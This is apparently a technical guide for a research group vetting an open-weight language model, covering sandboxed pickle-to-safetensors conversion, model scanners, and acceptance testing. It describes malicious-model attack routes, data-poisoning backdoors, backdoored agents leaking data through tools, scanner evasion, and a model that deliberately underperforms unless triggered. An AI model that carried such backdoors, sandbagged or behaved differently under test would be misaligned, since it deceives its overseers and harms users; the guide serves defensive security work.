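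This work is unnecessary for many models because the publisher also provides a safetensors copy. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickles in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories. Repositories with both formats received about 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickles received more than 400 million. Pickles are less common in newer repositories. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. These figures describe what publishers offer, and it is unknown how many organizations convert the pickles they download.

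People who fine-tune a model sometimes publish a pickle file of their training settings alongside the safetensors weights. The quarantine script can delete this file, because the model runs without it.

When the only copy of the weights is a pickle, the group can follow five steps:

1. Scan the file, and stop if the scan finds something plainly hostile.
2. Open it in an isolated environment, with PyTorch's restricted loading mode on.
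3. Write out the tensors (the arrays of numbers) alone, as safetensors.
4. Compare the new file with the old one in a second isolated environment.
5. Destroy both environments and keep only the new file and the logs. Hostile code could otherwise stay behind and tamper with the next model.

### What scanners catch and miss

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without carrying them out and checks which functions they would import. A scanner that uses a blocklist flags functions listed as dangerous and lets everything else through, so it misses dangerous functions that nobody thought to list. A scanner that uses an allowlist flags everything except the functions that ordinary models need, so it also flags harmless models that do something unusual.

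Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could read | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Allowlist, then a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

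The last two columns cover only the files each scanner could read. ModelScan couldn't read 218 of the 1,051, so an organization that lets unread files through would miss more than the table suggests.

In an earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious models. Five used unsafe functions that weren't on its list, and three brought in harmful content through an innocent-looking function. The scanner stopped reading the last one at an early end marker. Attackers can also exploit differences in how a scanner and a machine learning framework unpack the same file. All three older scanners failed to read seven samples of this kind.

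A file's extension can also cause a scanner to misidentify it. Digregorio and colleagues found in a 2025 study that one of Hugging Face's scanners detected a malicious pickle under some file extensions but labeled the same file "not a pickle" under others. The group's script should therefore identify a file's format from its contents.

Fickling's default allowlist contains little beyond Python's built-in types, so it flagged nearly every harmless model. In a different collection, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026) found that Fickling flagged only 37.8% of harmless models. They probably used a mode that trusts common machine learning libraries.

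Hugging Face's own labels have the same problem. Of the 8,859 scanned pickles that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, 2,998 (34%) were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". They inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image recognition models from the YOLO family, whose pickles use `getattr`, a general-purpose Python function, to rebuild the model. An attacker could use the same function, so finding its name in a file doesn't show whether the file is malicious.

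DITTO looks at how a model uses each function. It steps through the pickle, recording imports and function calls without running them, then discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model to judge. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others. The result depends heavily on the language model. With a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of those it missed were harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also hide text in a pickle to mislead the language model, and the researchers ran only preliminary tests of this. They assembled the benchmark themselves, so an independent test could give worse results.

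Malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. In 2026 Digregorio and colleagues checked 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and found 23 malicious ones. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would raise about 22,400 false alarms on that many files, and DITTO about 550. The benchmark includes harmless models chosen because they had set off scanners, so the true numbers could be lower.

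An alarm should therefore make a person look at the file, and a clean scan shouldn't excuse a model from isolation.

| Scan result | What the group does |
|---|---|
| The scanner couldn't read the file | Stop until someone knows why |
| Instructions that run commands or open network connections | Refuse the model |
| An unfamiliar function from a well-known library | Look it up and, if its use makes sense, continue in a virtual machine |
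| Nothing found | Continue in isolation |

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only`, can stop a harmful instruction that a scanner would only report. It applies an allowlist while the file loads, so the file can't make Python import anything outside the list. According to PyTorch, the mode has been on by default since version 2.6, unless the caller supplies a different pickle module. It permits ordinary tensors, the dictionary that names them and some basic Python types. The permitted classes in the source code, PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, include `Parameter` (a tensor that training adjusts), `OrderedDict` and `Counter`.

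The exact list of functions depends on the installed version. Qin and colleagues documented the list in 2.13.0 and know of no attack that uses only the functions on it. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether such an attack is possible.

In tests by Kellas and colleagues, restricted loading blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 157 of 252 harmless ones. It loaded every harmless model from 12 libraries and none from the other four: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that developers can save tensors inside larger Python objects. Models from the four libraries contain objects of this kind that the allowlist doesn't cover.

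Among 1,426 popular repositories with only pickles, 15.4% had at least one file that restricted loading blocked. This has led some developers to turn it off. The flair library turns it off inside its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without changing any setting.

The group's checkpoint holds only named tensors, so restricted loading should work. If it fails, the error message will normally include the name of the function or class that PyTorch blocked, and a reviewer should find out why a file of weights needs it. Users can add a class to PyTorch's allowlist, which is safer than turning off restricted loading, but each added class is another that a malicious file could exploit.

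PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library by analyzing the library's source code, which took a median of 14 seconds per library. If a model refers to something outside the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops only if the program tries to use it. It blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, including 17 of 18 from flair. It loaded only 15 of 51 from the newer YOLO version, so some models would still need an unrestricted load in strict isolation.

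PyTorch's restricted mode had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction until version 2.6 fixed it. In 2026 tests by Digregorio and colleagues, the attack took effect when the model processed its first input, so a file that loads without visible problems may still be dangerous to run.

### Safe modes that rebuild the whole model

PyTorch's restricted mode loads a model's numbers but not its code, which the user has to get elsewhere. Keras and Skops try to rebuild the complete model safely, which is harder. All six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues reported in 2025 were in Keras or Skops.

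A Keras file includes a text description of the model's layers. The researchers found that the loader would accept an ordinary Python function in place of a layer and run it with arguments from the file. Keras 3.9 limited the loader to a list of trusted modules, but the researchers found functions inside Keras itself that an attacker could misuse, including one that turned safe mode off. Keras's developers then tightened the checks on which objects a file may use. Users also got no warning that safe mode didn't apply to older files.

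Skops lists the types in a model so that users can approve or refuse them. Its developers have fixed three flaws. In two of them, the software checked one name and then used another, so a user could approve something harmless and get something else. In the third, the tool for writing model cards switched to ordinary pickle loading if the file wasn't in the expected format.

A ban on pickle files wouldn't have stopped most attacks that used these flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The group should use an isolated environment to open any file that describes a complete model, whatever its format.

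### Choosing and setting up an isolated environment

The three kinds of isolation in common use differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel (the core of its operating system) the untrusted code can reach.

| | How it separates code from the host | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel hides other files, programs and networks | Code still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let it escape | Little; most teams already use containers |
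| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program handles most requests that would go to the kernel | Flaws in that program | Slower when reading and writing files; some software won't run |
| Virtual machine | The code gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | Flaws in the software that simulates the hardware | More memory and setup |

A container with a user-space kernel is a reasonable choice for the group's checkpoint, because restricted loading already blocks most attacks. An unrestricted load should take place in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value. The command below starts a container using gVisor, whose runtime is called `runsc`:

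```
docker run --rm --runtime runsc \
  --network none --read-only \
  --user 10001:10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 48g --memory-swap 48g --cpus 8 --pids-limit 256 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=1g \
  --mount type=bind,src=/quarantine/assistant-8b,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/convert/assistant-8b,dst=/out \
  registry.example/convert@sha256:51be... \
  python /app/convert.py
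```

The settings work as follows:

- *No network.* Hostile code can't send data out or fetch more code. On a rented cloud machine, this also blocks the local address that hands out cloud credentials.
- *No credentials.* The command shares no home folder, tokens or password variables with the container.
- *Read-only input.* Code in the container can't alter the original file, which the group needs for the comparison.
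- *One output folder.* The folder should be on its own 40-gigabyte volume so that the container can't fill the host's disk. The script that collects the result should accept one regular file with the expected name and refuse links, because a link could point to a private file on the host.
- *Resource limits.* The container gets fixed amounts of memory and processor time and a maximum number of processes. A timer on the host should also stop it after 30 minutes.

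Conversion only copies numbers, so the container doesn't need a graphics processor (GPU) and should not have access to one. Programs use a GPU through a large, complicated driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel. A container with GPU access can send requests directly to that driver, and a flaw in it could give an attacker control of the host. gVisor has to pass GPU requests to the same driver, so it loses some of its advantage. A virtual machine is safer because it can take over a whole GPU and use its own driver. But a GPU can read and write the computer's memory directly, so the host then depends on its hardware settings to limit which memory the GPU can reach.

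### Monitoring the load

Isolation limits what hostile code can do, but the group also needs to know if a file tried something. The 2026 system by Digregorio and colleagues, called RE-MOAT, watches how a model interacts with the operating system. Models that use the same framework do much the same things while loading, so anything else is suspicious. The system works like this:

1. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded their system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system.
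2. They translated the calls into actions, such as reading a particular file or starting a program. They then listed the expected actions for each framework and phase, such as loading a model or running it. Each list has between four and 21 entries.
3. To test a model, a control program first loads all the software libraries, so that their startup activity doesn't cause alarms. It then signals the monitor just before and just after the model loads.
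4. The monitor compares each action with the list and logs any that isn't on it.

RE-MOAT has no rules for particular attacks, but it detected all 31 sample attacks, which used published flaws, one unpublished flaw and a known way of misusing TensorFlow. Its 23 alarms on the 77,974 Hugging Face files were all correct. The researchers inspected only the files it flagged, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed. They also excluded about 10,800 files that needed extra software, and tested only what happens when a file is loaded.

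RE-MOAT's miss rate on a collection of 334 models depends on what counts as malicious. It missed no malicious models under the researchers' own definition, but 21 of 80 (26%) under the original dataset's labels. Eighteen of the 21 only printed a message or did something similar. Excluding these 18 is reasonable when measuring harm, but a publisher who hides a harmless command in a model may be practicing for a harmful one, so the group would probably want to know about such models.

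In the researchers' tests, RE-MOAT's monitoring added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds per load, plus 0.1 to 2.3 seconds of setup. The loading overhead grows roughly in proportion to file size, so a 16-gigabyte checkpoint could take longer. RE-MOAT has no defense against code that detects the monitor and does nothing harmful until the monitoring ends.

The researchers plan to release the code after peer review. Meanwhile, the group can use a general monitoring tool such as Falco, because the group's conversion program should only read one checkpoint and write one file after starting up. If the program tries to start another program, open a connection or read a password file, the conversion should stop, even if the isolation has already blocked the attempt. The alarm rules should ignore the startup period, because a simpler monitor in the 2026 comparison flagged a harmless model when a library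 briefly tested the network while Python was importing it.

### Converting the weights

This program does the conversion:

```python
import json, torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("/in/pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu",
                     weights_only=True)
first_name, tied, tensors = {}, {}, {}
for name, t in weights.items():
    place = (t.untyped_storage().data_ptr(), t.storage_offset(),
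             t.shape, t.stride())
    if place in first_name:
        tied[name] = first_name[place]
    else:
        first_name[place] = name
        tensors[name] = t.contiguous()
save_file(tensors, "/out/model.safetensors",
          metadata={"format": "pt", "tied": json.dumps(tied)})
```

Most of the program deals with tied weights, which many language models have because they use one table of numbers both to read words and to choose the next one. A pickle can store the table once under two names, but the function that writes safetensors files rejects tensors that share memory. The program therefore saves the table under one name and records the other in the file's header. Saving it twice would also work, but would waste about a gigabyte for a vocabulary of 128,000 entries with 4,096 numbers each.

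Conversion removes the pickle's executable code. It leaves a backdoor in the weights intact, because it copies every number exactly.

### Checking the converted file

The group runs a second program in a new container, with the original and the converted file both read-only:

```python
import json, sys, torch
from safetensors import safe_open

old = torch.load("/in/pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu",
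                 weights_only=True)
raw = lambda t: t.reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8)
with safe_open("/converted/model.safetensors", framework="pt") as new:
    tied = json.loads(new.metadata()["tied"])
    if set(new.keys()) | set(tied) != set(old):
        sys.exit("Missing or extra tensors")
    for name, a in old.items():
        b = new.get_tensor(tied.get(name, name))
        if (a.dtype, a.shape) != (b.dtype, b.shape) \
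                or not torch.equal(raw(a), raw(b)):
            sys.exit(f"{name} differs")
```

The program checks that both files have the same tensor names, then compares the number format, shape and bytes of each tensor. It compares bytes because ordinary comparison treats the special value "not a number" as different from itself, which would cause a false mismatch.

If the group had to load the pickle without restrictions, hostile code could interfere with this comparison too. PyTorch's usual checkpoint is a zip archive that stores the raw numbers in separate entries, so the group can compare those bytes with the new file without running the pickle. The comparison mostly catches mistakes, since a dishonest publisher could have published any numbers it liked and would gain little by changing them during conversion.

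People often convert a model and reduce the precision of its numbers at the same time, for example from four bytes to two. The numbers in the two files then can't match byte for byte, so conversion errors are harder to see. The organization should first convert the model without changing its numbers, then reduce the precision separately. It can check the second step by rounding the original numbers in the same way and confirming that the results are identical. The choice of two-byte format matters because float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers a much wider range with fewer digits.

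*Outputs.* The group then runs both versions on about 20 fixed texts and compares the scores for every possible next word. The scores should be identical if the software and processor are the same. This test catches problems that comparing tensors misses. For example, Transformers reconnects a tied table only if the model's configuration marks the weights as tied. If that setting is wrong, the output layer starts with random numbers and the model writes nonsense, even though every tensor in the file is correct. The group should use its reviewed modeling package for both versions and keep working in isolation, because this test opens the pickle again.

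*Hashes.* The lock file needs the hash of the new file and a record of where it came from:

```json
"model.safetensors": {
  "bytes": 16060522904,
  "sha256": "d20e...",
  "converted_from": {"file": "pytorch_model.bin", "sha256": "c47d..."},
  "converter_image": "sha256:51be..."
}
```

A security warning about the model would probably list the hash of the publisher's pickle, which no longer appears on any of the group's servers. If the inventory doesn't include that hash, a search for it would find nothing. The promotion script should leave the pickle out of the production folder and remove its entry from the lock file. The group can keep the original in restricted storage in case it needs to repeat the conversion.

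### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face has run a public service that converts models to safetensors and offers the result to the publisher as a pull request. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that the service opened users' pickle files in a way that allowed code inside them to run. An attacker could have stolen the access token of the bot account that makes the pull requests, then used that trusted account to propose altered weights to other repositories.

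PyTorch made restricted loading the default in version 2.6, so a converter that uses that version or later will refuse most malicious pickles unless its developers have turned the restriction off. Users still can't check how an outside service ran a particular conversion. If a repository has both formats, the group can compare them with the program above and do its own conversion of the pickle if they differ.

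### Time and disk space

The table assumes that a disk reads, writes and hashes one gigabyte per second. The last column is for a slower disk, at 0.2 gigabytes per second.

| Step | Data read or written | Fast disk | Slow disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the pickle | 16 GB | 16 s | 80 s |
| Convert | 32 GB | 32 s | 160 s |
| Compare the tensors | 32 GB | 32 s | 160 s |
| Hash the new file | 16 GB | 16 s | 80 s |
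| Load both versions to compare outputs | 32 GB | 32 s | 160 s |
| Total | 128 GB | About 2 minutes | About 11 minutes |

Running the 20 texts without a GPU might add several minutes. The two copies take up 32 gigabytes of disk space, and the conversion needs a little over 16 gigabytes of memory, well within the container's 48-gigabyte limit. A 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly nine times as long and need 280 gigabytes of disk space.

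Staff time costs more than computing. An engineer might need two days to build and test the isolated environment. After that, each model should take about half an hour of staff time, mostly to read the scan results and the monitoring log.

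## Testing a model's behavior before deployment

Converting the weights doesn't change how the model behaves, so the research group still has to run an acceptance test on it, a fixed set of checks with pass marks. The approver uses the results to judge whether the model can do the job.

### Setting the pass marks

Testers start by writing down the intended use, which determines most of what to test. For example, an organization's service might answer customers' questions about its software from the help pages, write short sample scripts, and look up a customer's own support tickets. The obvious failures to test for are then wrong answers, insecure scripts and leaked tickets.

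Someone then writes the pass marks, and the approver signs them before anyone runs the model. People who set the marks afterwards tend to accept whatever the model scored, especially with a launch date close. These marks are suggestions for the group's service:

| Area | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 500 past customer questions | At least 85% correct, and no more than 2 points below the current model |
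| Harmful compliance | 1,000 requests the service should refuse, and 200 harmless ones that sound similar | At most 10 harmful replies and 10 needless refusals |
| Data leakage | 3,000 attempts to extract invented secrets | No leaks |
| Insecure code | 300 requests for sample scripts | No more flagged scripts than the current model |
| Tool use | 300 tasks in a sandbox | No access to another customer's records |

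Real customer questions show how well a model does its task better than a public benchmark does, because the publisher may have trained the model on the benchmark. Someone has to remove personal details from the questions and write a correct answer to each. Graders shouldn't know which model wrote the answer they are reading.

A test for harmful compliance includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. A second model can label the replies, but a person should check a sample of its labels.

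To check for data leakage, the testers put invented secrets, such as a discount code and a fictional customer's phone number, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that the service gives the model) and in the test records. A script can then search every reply for them. Some attempts to extract the secrets should use instructions hidden in a help page, since the model reads those pages too. The script won't recognize a secret that the model has translated or spelled backwards, so someone also needs to read some of the replies.

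*Insecure code.* CodeQL or a similar analyzer can check the scripts, and a developer should look at whatever it flags.

For testing tool use, the sandbox contains a copy of the ticket system with fictional customers and logs every call the model makes. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes planted backdoors that made models with 7 to 20 billion parameters leak data through their tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. A grader who read only the replies, and not the log, could easily miss such a leak.

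### Comparing with the publisher's claims and the current model

The group should rerun at least one benchmark that the publisher reports, using the publisher's settings, because practitioners often get results that differ from the published ones. On 1,000 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 70% will usually score within three points of that, so a gap of ten points means something is wrong. The publisher may have exaggerated, or the group may have a damaged file, the wrong template or a different model from the one named on the page.

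The new model and the current one should answer the same 500 questions, because the questions that only one of them gets right are the evidence of which is better. Suppose both are right on 380, both are wrong on 40, only the new model is right on 50, and only the current one is right on 30. The new model then scores 86% and the current one 82%. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably better. An organization with no model in service can compare the new one with whatever does the job now, such as the search box on its help pages.

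### Testing the version that will ship

The publisher's benchmark figures normally describe the uncompressed model, but the group may want to run a quantized copy that takes up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which can change its answers. The chat template, system prompt and serving software can change them too. The full test therefore has to use the quantized files and send prompts through the service's own interface, the same path a customer's message takes. Checking the publisher's figures still requires the uncompressed model. If the uncompressed model does well and the quantized one fails, compression probably caused the problem.

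If the service filters the model's replies, the group should run the harmful requests with the filter on and again with it off. The first run shows what customers would see, and the second shows how much the service depends on the filter.

The results apply only to the combination of model, software and settings that the group tested. The record should therefore include the hashes of the model files, template and system prompt, the digest of the container image, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the replies vary. Rewriting the system prompt counts as a change to the combination. The automated parts of the test take little enough effort to repeat after every change.

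### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model leaks nothing in 3,000 attempts. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The group can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The same shortcut works for other sizes of test, so 300 clean prompts would put the rate below about 1%. A few failures raise the limit:

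| Failures in 3,000 prompts | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

A leak rate of 0.1% could still be too high. If the service had 20,000 conversations a month and each contained an attempt like those in the test, it could leak 20 times a month.

The calculation also fails if the prompts aren't independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 basic prompts may give little more information than the 30 would, and 30 clean results only show that the rate is below about 10%. Repeating the test until the model passes also makes the result misleading. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean run on 3,000 independent prompts, but a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten. The group should keep a third of its prompts for the final decision only.

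Backdoors are a different problem. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 random prompts include it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10000 ≈ 1%

It would take about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it once.

The clean result on 3,000 prompts is almost no evidence against such a backdoor, because the limit of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than the rate at which the backdoor would act. A model with this backdoor would pass the test 99.7% of the time. If the group believed beforehand that one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a pass should lower its estimate only to about one in 1,003. The backdoor's rarity on random prompts also doesn't protect the service, since an attacker who knows the trigger can type it on the day the service opens.

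One in a million is also a generous assumption. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into four pieces. A vocabulary of 49,152 pieces allows about six billion billion four-piece sequences.

Some backdoors are less precise and sometimes activate on ordinary prompts, which makes them easier to detect in testing. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a backdoor with a one-word trigger activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary prompts, and one with a five-word trigger on about 0.1%. At 0.1%, a test with 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once, but this helps only if the sandbox records the wrong action.

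Triggers that depend on meaning can also extend to related phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response, up to 97% of the time. The group could therefore add about 400 ordinary questions that mention politicians, countries, competitors, its own name and various dates. These would miss a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, but they could reveal one triggered by a topic.

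### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

A model can have a backdoor without its publisher knowing, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data they make up. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage.

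Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

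The group's 8-billion-parameter model is within this range, but the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make it steal customers' data. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. The researchers didn't test more complex behaviors, such as harmful actions by a model that uses tools, or whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text.

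Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison. An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can do this even more easily, since they control all the fine-tuning data.

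### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Several research teams have tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. The most practical method for the group's purposes comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and a backdoored model often repeats its poisoned training examples.
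2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its output differs from what it would write without the fragment.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's replies.

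The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the arithmetic above, that is consistent with an actual rate of up to about 21%. The 39 fixed-reply models that the researchers trained themselves all used the same trigger, so the detection rate may not hold for other triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and should be one layer of defense among several.

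There is little independent evidence on the scanner. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether their own backdoored model had memorized poisoned data and found only weak evidence that it had. This is a problem for the scanner because its first step depends on memorization. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from the published results that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

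Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The method produces a ranked list of suspicious topics for a person to review, and does not determine whether the model has a hidden behavior. It ranked relevant topics far higher than chance would, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers.

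Khilar's method checks a suspect model's weights for backdoors without running the model. It compares the weights with those of the original base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then picks the word fragment to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An attacker who knew the method could train the model to avoid detection without weakening the backdoor.

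BAIT, an earlier scanner, tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden reply and checks whether the model continues it the same way whatever the question. It won the language model track of a US government competition, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). It did less well in a retest by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who were promoting a rival scanner. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produced both false alarms and misses on models that write code.

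Someone who can't get a model's weights, for example because the model is inside a vendor's product, can test it only by sending prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared feeding a model's replies back to it with repeating the same prompt.

| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
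| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| BAIT, retested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Probability of each next word | 1.5 to 8 billion | 43% to 92%, depending on the model | Not given |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean model | Mostly about 7 billion | Ranked list, no verdict | Not applicable |
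| Khilar | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Under 1 billion | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after an adjustment, 2 of 6 before |
| Replies fed back as prompts | Prompts and replies | Six models | Trigger appeared in 2.16% of tries | 2 of 1,185 tries |
| Same prompt repeated | Prompts and replies | Six models | Trigger appeared in 0.83% of tries | 0 of 1,200 tries |

*ToxScreen* is the broadest outside test of how hard the problem is, though it didn't include Microsoft's scanner. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean copy of the model. Methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a string never found the planted one and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make almost any model misbehave.

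Researchers tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked them by how often each caused the behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had added it to the list, which a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. The hardest case to detect was a model with no trigger phrase, which wrote negatively about one famous person whenever he came up.

Testers who know a backdoor's harmful behavior may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behavior to a trigger based on meaning, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs certain networks' weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection would find. These proofs don't cover backdoors created by training on poisoned examples, which may be easier to detect.

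IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a multi-year program on hidden backdoors in machine learning models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that analyzing a model's weights works best on small models, that searching for triggers works better on large ones but takes much more computing, and that backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem. They also found that ordinary models pick up accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone acted maliciously.

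For the research group, a Microsoft-style scan is still far more informative about a fixed-reply backdoor than 3,000 random prompts. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor and the published detection rate held, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor to about one in 8,000. With a 1% false alarm rate, only about 8% of alarms would be real, but each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that someone can try in a few minutes. The group should first test its chosen scanner on some of the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released, which include versions of Llama-3.1-8B. If the scanner can't find a known backdoor on the group's own machines, it isn't worth running on an unknown model.

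If the group finds a backdoor, it should reject the model rather than repair it. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone.

### Useful testing and false assurance

Acceptance testing is worthwhile mainly because it catches ordinary faults. A few hundred prompts will usually reveal a broken conversion, a missing template, a mislabeled model, or a model that readily gives dangerous advice. These faults are probably far more common than backdoors, and customers would find them if the testers didn't.

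Behavioral tests can occasionally reveal signs of tampering as well. Hughes and colleagues trained models to drop their refusals after a trigger, but some also complied with many harmful requests without it, 23% of the time for one 8-billion-parameter model and 45% for a 12-billion-parameter one. Both would fail the group's harmful compliance test. In some backdoored models, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to ten points from those of a clean model given otherwise identical training. The group won't have such a clean model for comparison.

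The argument against testing is that a pass can make people careless. In *ToxScreen*, backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean model's, so a good score is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. A manager who sees "passed 3,000 security tests" may reasonably conclude that the model is safe to connect to the billing system. Some models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Haselhorst and colleagues included one in their study that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless a trigger was present.

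This is an argument against how people use the results, and the group can answer it in its report. The report should list what the testers tried, give the upper limit for each failure rate, and state that the test can't rule out a backdoor. A pass should clear the model for its intended use, but it should not be a reason to give the model more access.

### Limiting the harm from a missed backdoor

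Since the group can't rule out a backdoor, it should design the service on the assumption that the model might have one.

*Fewer permissions.* The ticket tool should be read-only and use the logged-in customer's access. A trigger would then expose only what that customer could already see. This is the most reliable of the three measures because it works even if nobody notices the trigger.

A separate program can block replies that contain passwords, personal details from another account, or links to unfamiliar websites, and it can scan sample scripts before the customer sees them. It won't catch replies that are biased or subtly wrong.

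The service should log the model's tool calls and raise an alarm when one is refused. Staff can also read a random sample of conversations. If they read 200 of 5,000 conversations in a week, a single triggered conversation has a 4% chance of being in the sample, while an attacker who used the trigger 50 times that week would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once. Monitoring works better against repeated abuse than against one damaging use, and it's only useful if somebody can withdraw the model quickly.

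### What the test costs

These estimates are in hours and assume that grading an answer takes one minute. The first test compares two models, and later tests reuse the current model's grades.

| Task | First test | Each later model |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and set pass marks | 6 | 1 |
| Collect customer questions and write correct answers | 24 | 2 |
| Write the other prompts and build the sandbox | 32 | 2 |
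| Run the tests and fix faults in them | 8 | 2 |
| Grade answers | 17 | 8 |
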